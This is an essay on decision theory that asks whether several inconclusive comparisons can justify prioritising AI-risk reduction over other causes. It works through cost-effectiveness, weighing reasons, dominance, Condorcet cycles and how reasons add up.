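# Combining several inconclusive reasons for prioritising one cause over another

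## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments, foundations and charities divide limited money among problems that have little in common. People who study that choice use the term *cause* for anything to which someone can direct money or effort, such as malaria, pandemics or a local food bank. One of the newer causes is AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence brings about a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The case for putting it ahead of other causes often consists of several considerations. None is decisive alone, and it is not obvious how strong they are together.

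One version of the case takes the form of a list:

- Reducing AI risk costs less than action A.
- It costs less than action B.
- It costs less than action C.
- No one has proved that it is the best use of resources.
- The comparisons together still support choosing it.

A, B and C stand for things that societies already pay for, and several writers have each published an argument that uses only one such item. Lee's open letter to policymakers, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, uses military spending. The United States spends about 8,000 times as much on its armed forces as on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lee infers that anyone content with both budgets must also believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. If military risk is at most an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, then the chance of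 such a catastrophe from AI would have to be at most 0.001%. The median estimates Lee cites from AI experts and forecasters are 2% or more.

The philosopher Toby Ord chose a homelier comparator, in a talk that NTI's *Risky Business* reports: humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the output that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* builds on Jones to argue that most countries' present conduct implies a willingness to sacrifice at least a few percent of national income against AI risk. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the ways of doing the most good.)

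These reasons do not prove that AI risk should come first, as critics have emphasised. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that anyone had found the best focus for reducing suffering and called for more foundational research on priorities. A defender of the list can accept all of that. The disagreement is over whether several weaker claims can support a choice when the strongest claim is missing.

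### Reasons, comparisons and conclusive arguments

A *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an option and that other considerations can outweigh. *Weighing Reasons*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs the benefit of resting. A *conclusive argument* settles the question by itself for anyone who accepts its premises. For example, the museum closes on Mondays and today is Monday, so it is closed.

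Anyone who accepts the premises about the museum must accept the conclusion, but most arguments about what to do are looser. The philosopher Carl Wellman called them *conductive*, and CNRS's *Conductive Argument*, an encyclopedia entry from the French national research centre, reproduces his examples. In one, you ought to take your son to the movie because you promised, it is a good movie and you have nothing better to do this afternoon. Each reason supports going, but none is conclusive. In another version, the lawn needs cutting, which is a reason against going. Two people can then accept all the reasons and still disagree about whether to go.

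A *comparison* is a claim that one option is better than another in a stated respect. An inequality such as bus fare < taxi fare can express it, but the taxi may still be better in other respects, such as speed. An option *dominates* when it is at least as good as every alternative in every respect that matters and better in at least one, like a flat that is cheaper, larger and nearer to work than any other on the market. Dominance would settle which cause to prioritise, but it is seldom found where people still disagree. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British officials who must choose between options with conflicting objectives, recommends checking for dominance before scoring the options. It adds that someone has usually noticed a dominant option before commissioning the analysis.

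*Marginal value* is the good that the next unit of money or effort does, as opposed to the average over the whole amount. For example, a thirsty walker benefits greatly from a first glass of water but hardly at all from a sixth. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of £50 has an expected value of £5. Jones applies this calculation to public safety in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). If a society values a life at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000.

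### Two meanings of "less costly"

"Less costly" can mean a smaller outlay or a smaller cost for the same benefit. A £2 bottle of detergent that does ten washes is a smaller outlay than a £5 bottle that does fifty, but it costs 20p a load rather than 10p. How strong an argument the list of inequalities makes depends on which meaning "less costly" has there.

Ord's ice cream remark concerns only outlay. It suggests that humanity could afford to spend more on its long-term survival, and it may embarrass people about their priorities, but it does not show what an extra dollar would achieve. A ranking by outlay therefore does not show value for money. A ranking by benefit also does not show value for money, as the Government Analysis Function warns in its manual, which keeps costs out of the scoring of benefits.

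Lee's readers raised the difficulty at once in the comments on the letter. One pointed out that governments know how to buy more military strength, but nobody had specified what the safety money would buy. Another observed that the right ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the two risks. A third restated the claim that to defend the present budgets, a policymaker has to believe additional military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to their goals than additional safety spending.

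Lee had anticipated part of this in a footnote, which assumes that a 10% increase in either budget cuts the corresponding risk by a similar proportion. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because it turns a comparison of spending into a comparison of cost for a given benefit. Lee defends it by arguing that if there is even a 50% chance that extra safety spending works about as well as extra military spending, its expected effect is at least half as large, and a factor of two matters little beside a factor of 8,000.

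The 50% is an assumption, but the conclusion holds even under a much less favourable one. Suppose the two risks are equal in size and a 10% increase in safety spending cuts AI risk by only 0.1%, a hundredth of the military effect. A dollar would still reduce risk eighty times as much in AI safety as in defence. But the argument fails if safety spending increases risk. One commenter thought the obvious result of spending more was faster AI development rather than safer AI, and if that is right, a large gap between the budgets is no reason to close it. Lee replies that safety funding is so small beside the funding of AI development that an equal sum added to both would still favour safety. This reply rests on an empirical assumption about the effects of the money, which comparing budgets cannot test.

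### Three things that "adding up reasons" can mean

People speak of reasons "adding up" in three situations that look alike on paper and follow different rules.

**One option against several rivals.** Someone with a job receives two other offers. The reasons for staying may outweigh the reasons for taking Offer 1, and they may also outweigh the reasons for taking Offer 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a standard principle that an option is permissible if and only if the reasons for each alternative fail to outweigh the reasons for it. Each alternative therefore needs a separate comparison. Outweighing the reasons for Offer 1 doesn't strengthen the case for staying over Offer 2, and a third offer would need its own comparison. The list about AI risk is an example of this kind, because A, B and C are different rivals. Its strength depends on which rivals it covers, since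 a long list can still omit the strongest one.

**One option against one rival in several respects.** A tenant is choosing between two flats, one quieter and the other brighter. Suppose quiet carries 60% of the weight and light 40%. The quiet flat scores 80 for quiet and 40 for light, which gives it a weighted total of 64. The bright flat scores 50 and 70, which gives it 58. Adding the separate advantages in this way is the standard method in the Government Analysis Function's manual. The sum is valid only if the rate at which people would trade any one respect for another doesn't depend on how the options score in a third. According to the manual, when people are reluctant to state a preference because "it depends" on something else, that is a warning sign that this condition has failed.

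The choice of numbers can also decide the outcome. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) gives an example with four strong reasons for a conclusion and five moderate and five weak ones against it. If strong, moderate and weak reasons score 3, 2 and 1, the case against wins by 15 to 12. If they score 10, 5 and 2, the case in favour wins by 40 to 35. (The paper swaps the two verdicts, but its point holds.) The words "strong", "moderate" and "weak" give no reason to prefer either scale. Wellman accordingly compared weighing reasons to lifting objects by hand, which can show that one is heavier without showing how much either weighs.

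**Several arguments for one factual claim.** If the pavement is wet, the gutter is dripping and a neighbour reports a storm, it probably rained overnight. These are pieces of evidence about what happened, not reasons for choosing an action. Arguments that AI risk is above 1% are also evidence for a factual claim. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identified at least six distinct arguments, any of which a person can believe without believing the others, although its author conceded that they overlap significantly. Sinick (2013), in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, held that many independent weak arguments can together make a claim highly probable. This depends largely on their independence. If the neighbour knows about the storm only from having seen the same wet pavement, the report adds almost no evidence. A commenter on *Ten arguments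 that AI is an existential risk* similarly objected that the arguments collected there were not independent enough for anyone to assess the force of each one separately and then combine the results.

Confusing these situations leads to predictable errors. A reader who treats three inequalities as three pieces of evidence for the same conclusion will grow more confident with each one that reducing AI risk is the best option available, when each may only have ruled out one more alternative. A reader who treats them as three advantages over a single alternative will add them up, although each inequality compares reducing AI risk with a different alternative.

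The three also depend on one another. Arguments about the facts determine the probability of catastrophe, which is used to estimate the expected benefit of reducing AI risk. That estimate is then used in the comparison with every rival cause, at least where "less costly" means a smaller cost for the same benefit. If the probability is wrong, every item on the list is wrong in the same direction, no matter how many items there are.

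### Why a choice can rest on less than a proof

Someone considering a theory can withhold judgement until more evidence arrives, but a finance ministry setting a budget has no equivalent option. If the budget closes at the end of March and nobody has decided, the money goes where it went last year or stays unspent, and either result has advantages and disadvantages, like any other choice.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), on the risks of artificial general intelligence, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible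 harms are severe, though it admits that precautions adopted on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It does recommend waiting on some risks, because later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy. On this view, waiting is one option among others, and its merit depends on what one expects to learn and what could go wrong in the meantime.

International environmental policy has long accepted a standard of evidence short of proof. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, a government that applied the principle to AI risk would still need some evidence that a measure was worth its cost.

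Often one can also make the decision without knowing which option is best. *When You Don't Know the Optimal Answer* gives the example of a collector who can buy a painting for $5 million. The collector only needs to know that the painting is worth more than the price, not whether it is worth $6 million or $100 million. Traders likewise sell a company's stock on news of a scandal without knowing how far it will fall. The essay's author cannot say how large a chance of extinction would be acceptable for the benefits of superhuman AI, but is fairly confident that policymakers should give AI safety more weight than they do now.

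That is a question about marginal value, and it is much easier than finding the ideal budget. It can still be hard, though the painting example doesn't show this. A collector who has only $5 million and must choose between two paintings at that price has to know which is the better buy. Funders with fixed budgets are usually in that position. They have to compare spending on AI risk with whatever else the money would have paid for.

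## What a set of comparisons proves

Each item on the list compares reducing AI risk with a different rival, so showing that it beats one doesn't show that it beats the next. Adding the comparisons together loses information. If reducing AI risk costs less than A, less than B and less than C, then three times its cost is less than the cost of A, B and C combined, so it costs less than their average. If the rivals cost $8m, $9m and $12m, the average is about $9.7m. A programme costing $9.5m would cost less than that average but more than two of the three rivals. The original list was stronger because it showed that reducing AI risk costs less than the cheapest rival.

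### Several rivals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares weighing several options to a tournament in which each option faces every other. An option is permissible only when no alternative's reasons outweigh its own, so a single defeat rules it out, however many contests it has won. An option is required when it is the only permissible one.

The comparisons have to include everything the chooser could do, because whether an option is justified can depend on the alternatives. In the encyclopedia's example, whether you may kill Steve depends on whether killing him is the only way to stop him from killing your family. A funder could keep the money until next year or divide it between two causes, but a list of rival causes leaves out both options.

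Options can also be too vague to compare. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, has good reason to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which suggests that he should decline. One answer is to weigh only fully specific options: accepting and writing, accepting and not writing, and declining. "Reducing AI risk" is as vague as "accepting". It covers both grants that would make AI systems safer and grants that would mainly speed up AI development, which one of Lee's commenters feared. Comparing causes is of little use until someone specifies what the money would buy in each.

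A cause can be unbeaten in a set of comparisons without being better than every rival. Two options may tie exactly, or they may be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. If a career in philosophy and a career in law are on a par, an extra $100 a year for the philosopher normally leaves them on a par. AI risk and pandemics could also be on a par, in which case a funder may choose either. So if a complete set of comparisons showed only that no rival outweighs AI risk, a funder would be permitted to choose AI risk but not required to. Not everyone accepts parity, and one objection is that it conflicts with standard decision theory.

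Some philosophers think the principle demands too much. Stephen White points out that whenever you spend money on yourself, you could have given it to the world's poorest people, so the principle makes you justify each purchase against their suffering. This objection is about private life and has less force for a foundation that exists to give money away.

Listing reasons is harder still because the weight of a reason can change with the alternative. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can keep the promise, save the child at the cost of severe burns, or stand and watch. Suppose the reason to save the child has a weight of 100 and the promise a weight of 25. If your only options were to watch or rescue, you would be allowed to watch, because morality does not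 oblige you to accept severe burns. The reason for watching must then weigh at least 100, and the encyclopedia gives it 500. Yet watching is plainly wrong when you could be keeping your promise, so in that comparison the reason for watching must weigh less than 25.

The puzzle is how 25 can defeat something that 100 could not. The encyclopedia's solution is that watching spares you the burns only in comparison with the rescue. Going to the café spares you the burns too. Against the café, then, the reason for watching weighs nothing, and 25 beats 0. (The encyclopedia concedes that its numbers go too far, because 500 against 100 would forbid the rescue, which most people would call heroic.)

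The strength of a reason for prioritising one cause can depend on the alternative. Protecting future generations may be a strong reason to prioritise reducing AI risk over shortening hospital waiting lists, but it is a much weaker reason to prioritise it over preventing engineered pandemics, which would also protect future generations. A funder therefore can't estimate the strength of the case for AI risk once and use that figure in every comparison.

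Price is another reason of this kind. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mediumella's fairly high prices are a reason to choose Cheaptastic instead, but not to choose Gourmeterrific, which is even more expensive. Similarly, low cost is a reason to prioritise AI risk only over causes that cost more.

### The cheapest option can be second best

Even against dearer rivals, low cost is not enough. Take these invented figures, in which a "unit" is any measure of benefit that applies equally to all four options:

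| Option | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | $6m | 10 units | 1.67 |
| A | $8m | 12 units | 1.50 |
| B | $9m | 20 units | 2.22 |
| C | $12m | 15 units | 1.25 |

Reducing AI risk costs less than each of A, B and C, so every comparison on the list is true. But B does a third more good per dollar than reducing AI risk, so a funder who wants to do the most good with their money should start with B.

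Adding the premise that reducing AI risk does at least as much good as each rival would repair the argument. An option that costs less than another and does at least as much good dominates it, at least if only cost and benefit matter. In the table, however, AI risk has the smallest benefit of the four causes, so it dominates none of the others. Dominance is easier to find among single measures than among whole causes. *When You Don't Know the Optimal Answer* claims that AI policy still offers many steps that would improve safety without significantly harming other goals, such as legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty on leading developers to publish safety protocols. If so, those steps need no delicate weighing, but the claim doesn't extend to the cause as a whole.

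Without dominance, the funder has to compare ratios. Reducing AI risk is better value than a rival when the ratio of its benefit to the rival's is higher than the ratio of its cost to the rival's. It costs three quarters as much as A and does five sixths as much good, so it is better value than A. It costs half as much as C and does two thirds as much good, so it is better value than C. It costs two thirds as much as B and does half as much good, so it is worse value than B.

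This test also shows when a cost comparison is informative even though nobody can measure the benefits well. At two thirds of B's cost, reducing AI risk would have to do more than two thirds as much good to beat B, and only a careful estimate could establish that. If it cost a hundredth as much as B, it would need to do just over a hundredth as much good, and a rough argument might be enough. The size of the gap in cost therefore matters a great deal, but the sign "<" shows only which cost is lower.

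A cause ranked second may still get funding, because programmes often come in fixed sizes. With $15m, the best purchase in the table is B together with AI risk, for 30 units. With $8m, B is too expensive, and the choice is between A for 12 units and AI risk for 10 units with $2m left over. AI risk is better only if the $2m can buy more than 2 units elsewhere. The best choice therefore depends on the budget, which the list of inequalities leaves out.

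### Several respects at once

Reasons can add up when they concern the same two options. Benjamin Franklin described a way of totalling them in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on a decision. Over three or four days, Franklin listed the reasons for and against a course of action in two columns. He then struck out reasons that balanced each other, such as one reason for and two against that together carried the same weight. The remaining reasons showed where the balance lay, and if nothing important occurred to him in another day or two, he acted.

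Suppose a funder has three reasons to prioritise AI risk over pandemics and two for the reverse. The funder judges that the smaller existing budget for AI risk offsets the better evidence about pandemic measures, and that AI's worse worst case offsets its shortage of tested projects. The funder then chooses AI risk for the remaining reason, perhaps that its staff know the field. Franklin's method needs no numerical scale, so it avoids the arbitrary choice between scoring reasons 3, 2 and 1 and scoring them 10, 5 and 2. But it assumes that each reason keeps its weight regardless of the others, which is false when reasons interact.

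Some methods of weighing pros and cons don't let weak reasons accumulate. Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, cite Franklin as a forerunner, but their formal method compares options by their strongest arguments. In its cautious version, an argument's strength is the lesser of how certain its premises are and how far the decision secures the important goals. One option is preferable to another if a single argument for it is at least as strong as every argument for the other. Their example is a person under a cloudy sky who dislikes carrying an umbrella but dislikes getting wet more. The argument that the umbrella will keep this person dry is the strongest, so no number of further small conveniences in leaving it at home would change the result.

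A funder who reasoned like that would give a long list of weak reasons no more weight than the best reason on it. The method suits someone who can rank goals and certainties but has no quantities to add. Franklin's method also requires judging when two small reasons equal one large one. Anyone who claims that several inconclusive reasons make a strong case needs to make that kind of judgement.

Striking out equal reasons amounts to doing sums with inequalities. If a project on AI risk has lower staff costs and lower equipment costs than a project on pandemics, its combined cost for both is also lower. We can add inequalities that point the same way, and we can first multiply any of them by a positive number. Subtracting them can give a false result. For example, 10 is more than 9 and 8 is more than 2, but 10 − 8 is less than 9 − 2.

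A linear inequality compares sums of fixed multiples of quantities, as in 2x + y > 3z. Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, states that one linear inequality follows from a list of others exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the items on the list (Kutateladze, 2010), so no cleverer argument can prove more from the same list. The lemma has many variants, and *Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) describes the version Farkas proved in 1902 as a hybrid of two modern ones.

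That form covers inequalities without constants. If the inequalities have constants, as in "x is at least 5", we can also weaken the result, for instance to "x is at least 3". *Affine Disjunctive Invariant Generation with Farkas' Lemma* (2023) uses this version and sets aside the case where the list contradicts itself, because anything follows from a contradiction.

The same procedure exposes contradictions. Carleton University's *Certifying infeasibility* gives three inequalities that look harmless:

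- 2x − y + z ≥ 2
- −x + y − z ≥ 0
- −y + z ≥ 0

Adding the first inequality, twice the second, and the third cancels all the unknowns and leaves 0 ≥ 2, so no values of x, y and z satisfy all three. The multipliers 1, 2 and 1 serve as a certificate, because anyone can use them to check the contradiction without solving the system.

The lemma implies that the three inequalities in the list about AI risk cannot be combined to show that reducing AI risk costs less than some further option D, because D's cost appears in none of them. The inequalities also leave out benefits, so even a thousand such cost comparisons would imply nothing about which option does the most good.

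A list of comparisons can support conclusions about causes that aren't on it if another comparison links them to one that is. Reducing AI risk costs less than B, so if B costs less than D, reducing AI risk also costs less than D. An advocate who wants to cover many rivals should therefore compare AI risk with one known to cost less than most of the others. The same advice applies to value for money. The lemma does not directly handle benefit per dollar, which is a ratio, but the comparison becomes linear once the costs are known. If reducing AI risk costs $6m and B costs $9m, reducing AI risk is better value when three times its benefit exceeds twice B's.

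### When the order of importance is enough

People often agree about which considerations matter more without agreeing about how much more, and the agreed order is sometimes enough to make a decision. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, give the example of a hiring committee whose members might dispute the exact weight of each qualification but can agree on their relative importance.

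Suppose a funder scores AI risk and one rival in three respects. AI risk is 3 points ahead in the most important respect, 2 points ahead in the next, and 4 points behind in the least important. It does not dominate, because it is worse in one respect. But the running totals of the differences, in order of importance, are 3, 5 and 1. None is negative, so AI risk wins under every set of weights that follows this order of importance.

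The reason is a rearrangement of the weighted sum, which Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, sets out in general form. Call the three weights w1, w2 and w3, from the largest to the smallest. The overall lead of AI risk is

3 × w1 + 2 × w2 − 4 × w3,

which equals

3 × (w1 − w2) + 5 × (w2 − w3) + 1 × w3.

The running totals are now the multipliers. The weights are in descending order, so neither bracket can be negative, and the sum is positive for any such weights that aren't all zero. With equal weights, the least favourable case, AI risk is still ahead by a third of a point.

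The conclusion depends on the order. If the respect in which AI risk is 4 points behind is the most important one, the running totals are −4, −1 and 1, and the order doesn't settle which cause has priority. Equal weights still put AI risk ahead by a third of a point, but weights of 50%, 30% and 20% put it behind by 0.7 of a point. Two people who agree on every score and on the order of importance could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error.

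Decision theorists call this relation *cumulative dominance*. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of American coins. One pile has six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, so it does not dominate. But it has more dollar coins, more coins worth at least fifty cents, and more coins altogether. Someone who knew only how the coins rank in value could tell that the first pile is worth more.

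Cumulative dominance is common in some kinds of data. Şimşek examined 51 datasets on subjects from medicine to sport and compared the objects in each dataset in pairs. On average, ordinary dominance (or an exact tie) held for 25% of the pairs and cumulative dominance for 58%. When Şimşek reduced every attribute to two values, high and low, the figures rose to 51% and 87%. In the original data, a rule that chose the cumulatively dominant object where there was one, and otherwise chose at random, was on average 91% as accurate as the full weighted formula.

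Those percentages should not encourage a funder much, because they may not hold for the choice between causes, even though the algebra does. Şimşek could estimate the weights from the true outcomes, but nobody has a record of prevented extinctions from which to estimate how much each respect matters.

The guarantee also requires "more important" to mean that a point in one respect counts for more than a point in another, so the funder must fix the scales before ranking the weights. If the funder recorded the third respect in units half the size, the deficit of 4 would become 8, the running totals would be 3, 5 and −3, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also assumes that the overall value is linear, so that each further point in a respect adds the same amount. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* tests how far the approach still works when that assumption is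 relaxed.

Şimşek considers a case in which nine attributes out of ten favour the same object but their order of importance is unknown, and calls that object a very good bet. The calculation behind this assumes that the ten weighted differences are independent and that each is equally likely to have any size between zero and the same maximum. On those assumptions, the chance that the one opposing difference outweighs the other nine together is less than one in three million.

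The assumption that the respects are similar in size is reasonable for, say, features of houses, but much less so for causes. If nine of the respects are things like administrative ease and the tenth is the chance of human extinction, few people would expect all ten to be similar in size. Nine small advantages do not establish that a cause is better, whether they favour AI risk or a rival, because the other cause could have one very large advantage that outweighs them.

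At the extreme, a single respect can decide a comparison. If four respects have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, each outweighs all the later ones combined. When every respect is either present or absent, the most important one in which two options differ then settles the comparison. Someone who gives the survival of humanity this kind of weight doesn't need additional reasons, but those who reject that weight will want to hear them and will still have to decide how they compare in size.

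### Counting respects can lead in a circle

A funder who distrusts weights altogether might simply count the respects in which each cause is ahead. With two causes and three respects on which they never tie, this always produces a winner. With three causes it may not. Suppose that a funder ranks AI risk, malaria and pandemics as follows (the rankings are invented):

| Respect | First | Second | Third |
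|---|---|---|---|
| How little others spend | AI risk | Malaria | Pandemics |
| Evidence that spending works | Malaria | Pandemics | AI risk |
| Size of the worst case | Pandemics | AI risk | Malaria |

AI risk beats malaria on how little others spend and on the size of the worst case. Malaria beats pandemics on how little others spend and on the evidence that spending works. Pandemics beat AI risk on the evidence and the worst case. Each cause beats one rival on two of these three criteria and loses to the other on two, so the comparisons form a cycle.

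The pattern is Condorcet's paradox, which usually concerns three voters and three candidates. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) sets out the same table with voters in place of respects. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) found such cycles in real data when it used majority comparisons to rank countries by industrial performance. One remedy in that paper, the Copeland rule, scores each alternative by how many others it beats, sometimes minus the number that beat it. In the table of causes, each cause beats one other and loses to one, so all three tie under this rule.

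A list of comparisons can't justify a choice if the comparisons form a cycle. One advocate could truthfully report that AI risk beats malaria on most counts, another that pandemics beat AI risk, and a third that malaria beats pandemics. If being ahead in more respects meant having the weightier reasons, every cause would have a rival whose reasons outweighed its own, and the pairwise principle would permit none of the three. Since the funder has to do something with the money, counting wins can't be the same as weighing reasons.

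Farkas' lemma gives another way to see the problem. If each cause had an overall value, the results would amount to three inequalities: AI risk is worth more than malaria, malaria more than pandemics, and pandemics more than AI risk. Adding these gives 0 > 0, so no overall values could produce all three results. Weighted scores avoid cycles because they give each option a single number, and numbers have an order.

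Counting the respects in which one cause beats another is safe when the respects rank the causes almost identically. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which treats the metrics used to compare AI models as voters, proves that majority comparison cannot cycle if all the rankings are the same except that some swap one particular pair. Causes that appeal to different people for different reasons are unlikely to meet this demanding condition. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's actual preferences go in circles.

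### Comparing two options directly

In practice, someone has to estimate these scores. The usual advice is to estimate each option's value separately and choose the highest, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* that this can be worse than comparing the options directly.

In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob must choose between two projects that both reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much project X would cut emissions, then how much good each unit of reduction does, and multiplies the two. Bob does the same for project Y. Neither is biased, and each trusts the other. They choose the project with the higher product.

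A tonne of emissions reduction does the same good in both projects, so X is better exactly when it cuts emissions by more. But Alice and Bob have estimated the value of a tonne separately, with different errors. Suppose they correctly estimate that X would cut emissions by 120 tonnes and Y by 100. If Alice values a tonne at 0.8 and Bob values it at 1.1, X scores 96 and Y scores 110, so they pick the worse project. Comparing the tonnes directly would have given them the right answer without knowing the value of a tonne, because that shared uncertainty cancels out.

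One of three objections Christiano considers is that Alice and Bob could each have revised their estimate after seeing the other's work. He agrees that this would have solved their problem, but replies that real estimates rarely contain exactly the same intermediate quantity. An estimate for a health programme and one for an education programme in poor countries may have no step in common, although both depend on uncertain views about how those societies will develop. Using each estimate to correct the other could then be very complicated, and each correction might require further corrections. Someone who had already drawn every possible inference from the evidence would avoid this problem, but nobody has done that.

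Christiano argues that the same problem arises with a single person, whose estimates are also inconsistent. Someone who estimates A and B separately, and then estimates them together, rarely finds that the separate estimates add up to the combined one. A commenter on the post supported him with an experiment by the psychologists Vul and Pashler, who asked the same people the same trivia questions three weeks apart. Averaging a person's two answers improved accuracy by a third as much as averaging the answers of two different people. This suggests that part of a person's error varies from one occasion to the next, but also that a single estimator has less of the problem than Alice and Bob, as Christiano accepts.

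The last objection is that the example is artificially neat, and that real comparisons seldom have a common factor to remove. Christiano thinks people already remove one when they ask which of two treatments improves health more, without asking how much health matters. They can then ask how many more people one treatment reaches and how much more it helps each of them, and treat the less important differences as cancelling out. This resembles Franklin's striking out of equal reasons and has the same weakness, because a difference that someone wrongly dismisses as small will be left out of the answer.

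Christiano suggests that in some cases even a rule as crude as doing the cheapest thing will predictably beat a comparison of independent estimates. This is the best defence available for a list that mentions only cost, but the rule makes sense only if estimates of benefit are almost worthless and the funder had no prior reason to expect one option to do much more good than another. With the figures in the earlier table, the rule picks AI risk over B, which does twice as much good for 50% more money.

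Some comments on the post discuss a less drastic remedy. One commenter thought an estimator should leave very noisy terms out of a sum. The reply was that it is better to keep them and pull each one towards the value that seemed likely beforehand. If the noise is a thousand times larger than the signal, the two policies give nearly the same result. If the noise is only moderate, discarding an estimate of benefit wastes information, and the funder should combine it with the cost instead of ranking by cost alone.

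For AI risk, the strength of Christiano's argument depends on which cause it is compared with. Programmes against AI risk and engineered pandemics both get much of their value from preventing human extinction. Estimates of that value differ enormously because they depend on how many people will live in the future and how much their lives should count today. A funder comparing the two programmes directly can set that question aside and ask which one reduces the chance of extinction more per dollar. If the programmes also save lives in lesser disasters, the value of preventing extinction only partly cancels out of the comparison.

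Much less cancels out in a comparison with malaria nets. The value of humanity's long-term survival affects mainly one side, so the result depends on it almost as much as a separate estimate would. Comparisons with military budgets or ice cream are harder still, because the two sides share few of the quantities a funder would need to estimate.

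## When reasons for acting add and when they do not

Philosophers disagree about how often reasons keep their weight when combined, as Franklin's method requires, and about whether their strengths are quantities that can be added. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Shyam Nair imagines a cinema and a restaurant across a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the film nor dinner alone would be worth the toll, but the two together would be. If the toll is a reason of strength 25 to stay at home, and the film and dinner are reasons of strength 20 and 15 to cross, neither outweighs the toll alone, but together they do, by 35 to 25.

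Nair then changes the example so that the film's only showing and the restaurant's only sitting are at the same hour. Each is still a reason to cross, but nobody can enjoy both, so their combined strength is 20, the same as the film alone, and the toll outweighs them.

Neither the film nor the dinner has become less attractive. Someone who knew only that the two reasons had strengths of 20 and 15 could not tell whether their combined strength was 35 or 20.

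### The simple additive model

On the simplest view, a reason of strength *m* and another of strength *n* for the same act always together support it with strength *m* + *n*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone now rejects this view, because too many cases resemble the second story about the bridge.

Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, quotes an example from Itai Sher of two reasons whose strengths do not add. A doctor proposes a treatment. One reason to take it is that it would prolong the patient's life by at least one year, and another is that it would do so by at least two. Suppose it would add exactly two years, each worth 10. The reasons then have strengths of 10 and 20. Adding them counts the first year twice and gives 30, but the patient gains only 20.

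In an example from Henry Prakken, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain makes the heat more bearable, so for some runners the two together are a weaker reason to stay in than either alone. Another of his joggers likes running in warm rain so much that the combination is a reason to go out. Adding the weights of the two reasons cannot give either result, because the sum of two positive numbers is always larger than each of them. Similarly, in John Horty's medical example, each of two symptoms alone suggests a different disease that Drug A treats, but together they suggest a third disease, for which Drug A is the wrong medicine.

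Defenders of addition reply that heat and rain are the wrong things to add. They are *derivative* reasons, meaning they count only because of their connection with something else, here the misery of running. That misery is the basic reason, and there is less of it in warm rain than in dry heat. Someone who weighs it directly does not need to add heat and rain as further reasons.

Sher's example needs a different correction, because a longer life is plausibly a basic reason under either description. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) compares overlapping reasons like these to the top 60% and the bottom 60% of a phone. If the phone weighs 200 grams, spread evenly, each part weighs 120 grams. Adding them gives 240 grams, which counts the middle 40 grams twice, so we subtract 40 to get the phone's weight. For the patient, the repeated year counts for 10, and subtracting it from 30 leaves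 20.

A narrower principle survives, on which only basic reasons add, and only after a correction for overlap. But Nair points out that this principle does not cover the first story about the bridge, which made addition attractive in the first place. The film and the dinner are reasons to cross only because crossing is a means to them. The basic reasons support two different acts, watching the film and eating the dinner.

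Nair therefore proposes that basic reasons for different acts add when a person can do both. If doing one makes the other harder, he suggests multiplying the strength of the reason for the second act by the probability of managing that act after the first. If the film may overrun and the chance of still getting dinner is *p*, crossing is worth 20 + 15*p*, which exceeds the toll when *p* is greater than one in three. The formula gives the right answers in the two original stories, where *p* is 1 and 0. Nair presents it as a next step and not a finished theory, but it accounts for something the simple model missed, that the sum depends on what a person can obtain.

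### Weights that depend on the other reasons

Moral philosophers often try to measure the importance of a factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Keeling points out in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that the additive model would justify this method, since each factor would then make the same contribution in every case. Shelly Kagan objected in 1988 that a factor's contribution can depend on the other factors present. If so, the difference it makes in one pair of cases is little evidence of the difference it makes in another.

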